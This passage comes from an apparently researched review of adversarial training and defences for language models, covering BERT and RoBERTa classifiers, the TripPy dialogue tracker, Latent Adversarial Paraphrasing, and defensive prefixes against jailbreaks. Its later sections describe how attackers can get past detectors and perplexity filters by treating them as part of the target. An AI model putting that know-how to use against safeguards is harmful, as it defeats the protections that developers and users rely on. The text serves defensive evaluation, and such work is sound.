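Accuracy rose in every cell and in all twelve corresponding tests of RoBERTa. The training therefore also helped against three attacks that choose their words quite differently from PAT. In every test, prompt-based training did better than both training on generated examples and ASCC, an earlier method that trains a model on worst-case mixtures of synonyms' word vectors.

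Surprisingly, the gain was smallest against PAT, the attack that supplied the training prompts, for both models on all three datasets. On IMDB, PAT was already the weakest attack, so there was less room for improvement. On SNLI, a likelier reason is that some of PAT's rewrites change the correct answer, so the model should change its answer too.

Training on generated examples carried over less well. With BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points under the three search attacks but left accuracy under PAT almost unchanged. On IMDB, it raised accuracy by 24 to 42 points under the search attacks, and accuracy under PAT again stayed the same. The preprint does not name the attack that produced the training examples. If it was a synonym search such as TextFooler, the pattern makes sense, because the training would have covered the kinds of replacements the search attacks use but not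 PAT's freer rewording.

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the average over four attacks overstates the model's robustness. The lowest figure in each row is an upper limit on accuracy against someone who can use all four. For BERT, prompt-based training raised this limit from 24.1% to 30.6% on MR, from 7.0% to 50.3% on IMDB and from 25.4% to 34.6% on SNLI. On the short texts, MR and SNLI, the trained BERT still fails on most inputs when the attacker can choose among the four attacks. RoBERTa's limit rose more on these two datasets, from 28.0% to 45.3% on MR and from 22.0% to 36.7% on SNLI.

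All four attacks work mainly by replacing words, so the results do not show whether the training would help against misspellings, new sentences or a universal trigger. It might help with triggers in particular, because the training teaches the model to represent a review the same way with and without a misleading phrase in front. A tester could check this by adding LinkPrompt's phrases to the inputs of a classifier trained this way.

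### Retraining a dialogue tracker

Dong and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training on TripPy, the dialogue tracker they had built their attacks for. They ran the attacks on the requests in the training set, added the resulting examples to the training data and retrained the tracker. Its joint goal accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.3%.

Both figures come from the original test set, without any attack, so the six-point gain shows that the tracker became better at ordinary requests, not that it became more robust. The next table gives the results under attack, with joint goal accuracy first and attack success rate second, both in per cent.

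| Test | Original TripPy | Retrained TripPy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.3 | 67.3 |
| Word-level noise | 60.5 / 1.9 | 66.5 / 1.8 |
| Paraphrase | 60.3 / 5.6 | 65.9 / 5.5 |
| Speech disfluency | 56.5 / 9.3 | 61.4 / 10.1 |
| BERT filling without a prompt | 58.9 / 5.0 | 64.5 / 5.0 |
| Discrete prompt | 55.8 / 11.3 | 60.0 / 12.6 |
| Continuous prompt, maximised loss | 53.3 / 16.3 | 58.3 / 16.3 |
| Continuous prompt, minimised loss | 52.0 / 18.2 | 56.8 / 18.5 |

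After retraining, accuracy under attack rose by four to six points, but never by more than clean accuracy did. The attacks' success rates hardly changed. The most effective attack lowered TripPy's accuracy by 9.3 points before retraining and by 10.5 points afterwards. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks remain strong against the retrained tracker and call for better defences.

The effect of retraining on the discrete prompt is harder to judge, because the main results give the prompt's success rate against the original tracker as 16.0%, not 11.3%. The retrained tracker's 12.6% would be a modest improvement on 16.0%, but it is slightly worse than 11.3%.

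This is nearly the reverse of what Yang's group found, where clean accuracy fell a little and robustness improved. Others have also reported gains in ordinary accuracy. *PTP* cites work in which adversarial training improved image classifiers and models that combine images with text, and its own method is meant to improve performance rather than robustness. Altered requests may make a tracker rely less on incidental words in its training dialogues, such as "looking" in "I am looking for a cheap restaurant".

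If that is the reason, a misleading prompt may not be necessary. Dong and colleagues do not compare their examples with the same number of requests that BERT rewrote without a prompt, which might have produced the same gain. They also do not report how many examples they added or which version of the attack produced them, so a developer who wants to repeat the result would have to try several combinations.

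The comparison with other trackers depends on how the tester cleans up the values before scoring them. With the procedure used for CoCo, the retrained tracker leads CoCo by 4.7 points (67.3% against 62.6%). With TripPy's default procedure, the two are almost level (60.56% against 60.53%), though the retrained tracker still beats the original TripPy by 5.3 points, instead of 6.0 with CoCo's procedure. Adding the prompt-based examples therefore helped about as much as adding CoCo's generated conversations.

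Some of the added examples may be wrongly labelled, because heavy rewriting sometimes changed the meaning of a request while its label stayed the same. This could teach the tracker to record "cheap" whenever the word appears, even if the user says they don't want somewhere cheap. The error would have little effect on scores for a test set where people rarely mention a price range they don't want, but it could cause mistakes in real use.

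### Training models that follow instructions

A chat model answers in free text rather than choosing from a short list of labels, and its users ask for the same thing in many ways. Developers usually want it to answer well however a request is worded. The simplest method is to paraphrase some training prompts and pair each paraphrase with the original answer. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tested this method as a comparison, using a commercial language model to write one paraphrase for each of 10,000 prompts.

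Models handle most paraphrases well and fail on a few, so an average paraphrase is not much of a challenge. Fu and Barez measured how much answer quality varies between paraphrases on RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the best answer across paraphrases of the same request could score twice as high as the worst, according to a model trained to rate answers.

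The harmful paraphrases are hard to identify in advance. Fu and Barez cite earlier work in which perplexity, the model's internal states and asking the model itself all failed to identify them. They then measured the distance between each paraphrase and the original request inside the model, using the vectors that the model computes for the last token of each, halfway through its 40 layers.

On average, the paraphrase with the worst result was further from the original request than two paraphrases of that request were from each other. Distance from the original also had a modest rank correlation (0.36) with the loss of quality. However, GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases but not the original requests, so the paraphrases may be close together only because they share a style. Comparing the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine would avoid this problem.

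### Perturbing the model's internal representations

Because of this observation, Fu and Barez replace written paraphrases with changes to the model's internal vectors. They adapt latent adversarial training, which other researchers had used mainly against jailbreaking and other malicious attacks. In this method, the developer chooses a perturbation *δ* of limited size to harm the model's performance as much as possible, adds it to the vectors at one layer, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.

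A perturbation chosen in this way may change what the request means to the model. Fu and Barez therefore reverse the roles of harm and size. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), looks for the largest perturbation that barely changes the loss. If *J*<sub>0</sub> is the model's loss on the reference answer without a perturbation and *J<sub>δ</sub>* the loss with it, the inner loop solves

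$$\max_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_{\delta} - J_0| \leq \epsilon$$

The outer loop then keeps the perturbation fixed and adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to lower the loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[J_{\delta(x)}\right]$$

The limit on the loss is a proxy for keeping the meaning the same. Fu and Barez argue that a true paraphrase should not make the right answer much less probable.

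To enforce the limit, they turn it into a penalty with a variable weight *λ*. The inner loop minimises

$$-\lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda\big(|J_{\delta} - J_0| - \epsilon\big)$$

and updates *λ* after each step. Suppose *ε* is 0.1, the original loss is 1.20 and the current perturbation raises it to 1.50. The change of 0.30 exceeds the limit by 0.20, so *λ* increases and the next step puts more emphasis on bringing the loss back down. If the loss were only 1.25, *λ* would decrease and the perturbation could grow.

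A drawback of the constraint is that the model trains on requests that it represents as distant from the originals but can already answer almost as well. Ordinary adversarial training uses alterations that harm the model's performance, whereas here the developer deliberately keeps that harm below *ε*. If distance is only loosely related to harm, as the correlation of 0.36 suggests, the model will learn little from many of these perturbations.

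Yang and colleagues pull the two representations together, so that the classifier receives nearly the same input in both cases. In LAP, Fu and Barez leave the representations apart and train the rest of the model to produce the same answer from either. Their approach suits a model that writes whole answers, because the wording of a request often carries information about tone or format that the model should keep.

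Fu and Barez trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts with highly rated answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini to compare each model's answers to paraphrases of a request with GPT-4's answer to the original, then took the worst result for each request. LAP raised this worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

An improvement of half a point is small for a test with 100 requests, where a rate of around 30% has a margin of error of about nine points. It could easily be chance, even when both models answer the same requests. The larger improvements are more credible, especially if they recur across models.

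The procedure slows training but not the finished model, and it requires no extra paraphrases. For each prompt selected for adversarial training, the inner loop runs the model forwards and backwards several times to adjust the perturbation before the outer loop updates the parameters once. Fu and Barez limit this extra computation by applying the procedure to a random share of the prompts and using ordinary fine-tuning for the rest.

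### Repeated rounds and defensive prompts

The dialogue study stopped after one round of attack and retraining, and the old attacks still worked. An obvious next step is to attack the retrained model, add the new successes to the training data and train again, until the attack finds few errors. Software can do this automatically, but every round repeats the search. For IMDB, three rounds of TextFooler at the original number of queries would take about 85 million runs of the model. LAP achieves something similar with less computation, because it generates each perturbation against the model's current parameters and so never trains on outdated perturbations.

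Repetition also has risks. If a rewriting attack sometimes changes a text's correct label, each round adds more wrongly labelled texts. The model may also learn to resist one attack very well, which the developer may mistake for general robustness. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one quite different attack out of the training and run it, along with the clean test set, after every round.

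A developer can also leave the model's parameters alone and train a prompt to protect it. Mo et al. (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, attach a trained prefix to whatever the user writes. They tune it on both adversarial and harmless prompts, so that the model resists the former and still answers the latter. The prefix is thus a universal trigger in reverse, one fixed addition that is meant to prevent errors on any input. (Mo et al. also abbreviate their method to PAT, but it has no connection with the attack by Yang's group.)

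Mo et al. report that the prefix cut the success rate of advanced jailbreaks to nearly zero, kept the model useful for ordinary tasks and added negligible computation. A prefix is also easy to replace when new attacks appear, whereas retraining a large model is expensive. However, the result concerns refusals and does not show that a prefix would stop a model from misclassifying a reworded film review, where the model must find the right answer rather than decline to give one.

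Defences also work better against some jailbreaks than others. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks and eight defences. The defences made some attacks nearly ineffective, but others still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight in place.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against attacks designed to get around it. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences only against established attacks, so their results may understate what an attacker who knows the defence could do.

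Some defences use a detector, which tries to recognise adversarial examples before the classifier sees them. One detector relies on the fact that substituted words tend to be less common than the words they replace. Another learns to pick out altered words. According to Yang and colleagues, attacks that need only a model's outputs can still break such a defence if they treat the detector and the classifier as a single system.

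An attacker can search for text that gets past a detector without knowing how the detector works. If the search replaces "funny" with a rare synonym and the detector blocks the text, the search records a failure and tries a more common word, just as it would if the classifier had given the right answer. The detector does leave fewer usable replacements. An attacker can also search for universal triggers that get past the perplexity filter, by scoring each candidate phrase by the classifier's answer after filtering.

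Adversarial training has no separate component for an attacker to bypass, but the attacker's knowledge still matters. In the tests by Yang's group, TextFooler, SemPSO and BERT-Attack choose replacements based on the attacked model's responses, so they adapt to the trained model to some extent. This makes the results more convincing than a test with old examples would be. PAT does not adapt in this way.

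Even so, the attackers in these tests did not fully use what they could have known. TextFooler was still limited to five candidates per word, and Yang and colleagues do not report how the trained model performs against the original 50. An attacker who knew that the training used blanks and short verdicts could also switch to misspellings or added sentences, which the training did not cover.

Dong and colleagues seem to have tested their retrained tracker against a weaker attack than it could face. They describe checking how well their adversarial examples work against it, but do not mention tuning new continuous prompts on the retrained model, as an attacker with access to it would. Even the existing attacks succeeded about as often as before, so a harder test would not change the main conclusion, but the 18.5% success rate is probably not the highest that such an attacker could reach.

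To find out how well a defence holds up against an informed attacker, a tester should run every attack from scratch on the complete system, including any filter or added prompt. Each attack should have the same limits on meaning as before and at least as many candidates and attempts. If an attack uses gradients, the tester should compute them on the trained model, not the original.

The tester should also check that the model still responds to small changes that alter the correct answer. A classifier that ignores small changes may treat "the best movie" and "the worst movie" alike, and a tracker trained on carelessly altered requests may miss the word "not". Attack success rates don't measure this problem, because every unchanged answer counts as a success for the defence. To find out whether the model has become robust or merely less sensitive, the tester can use texts with minimal edits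 that do change the correct label, such as a hypothesis in which "kid" has been replaced with "girl".
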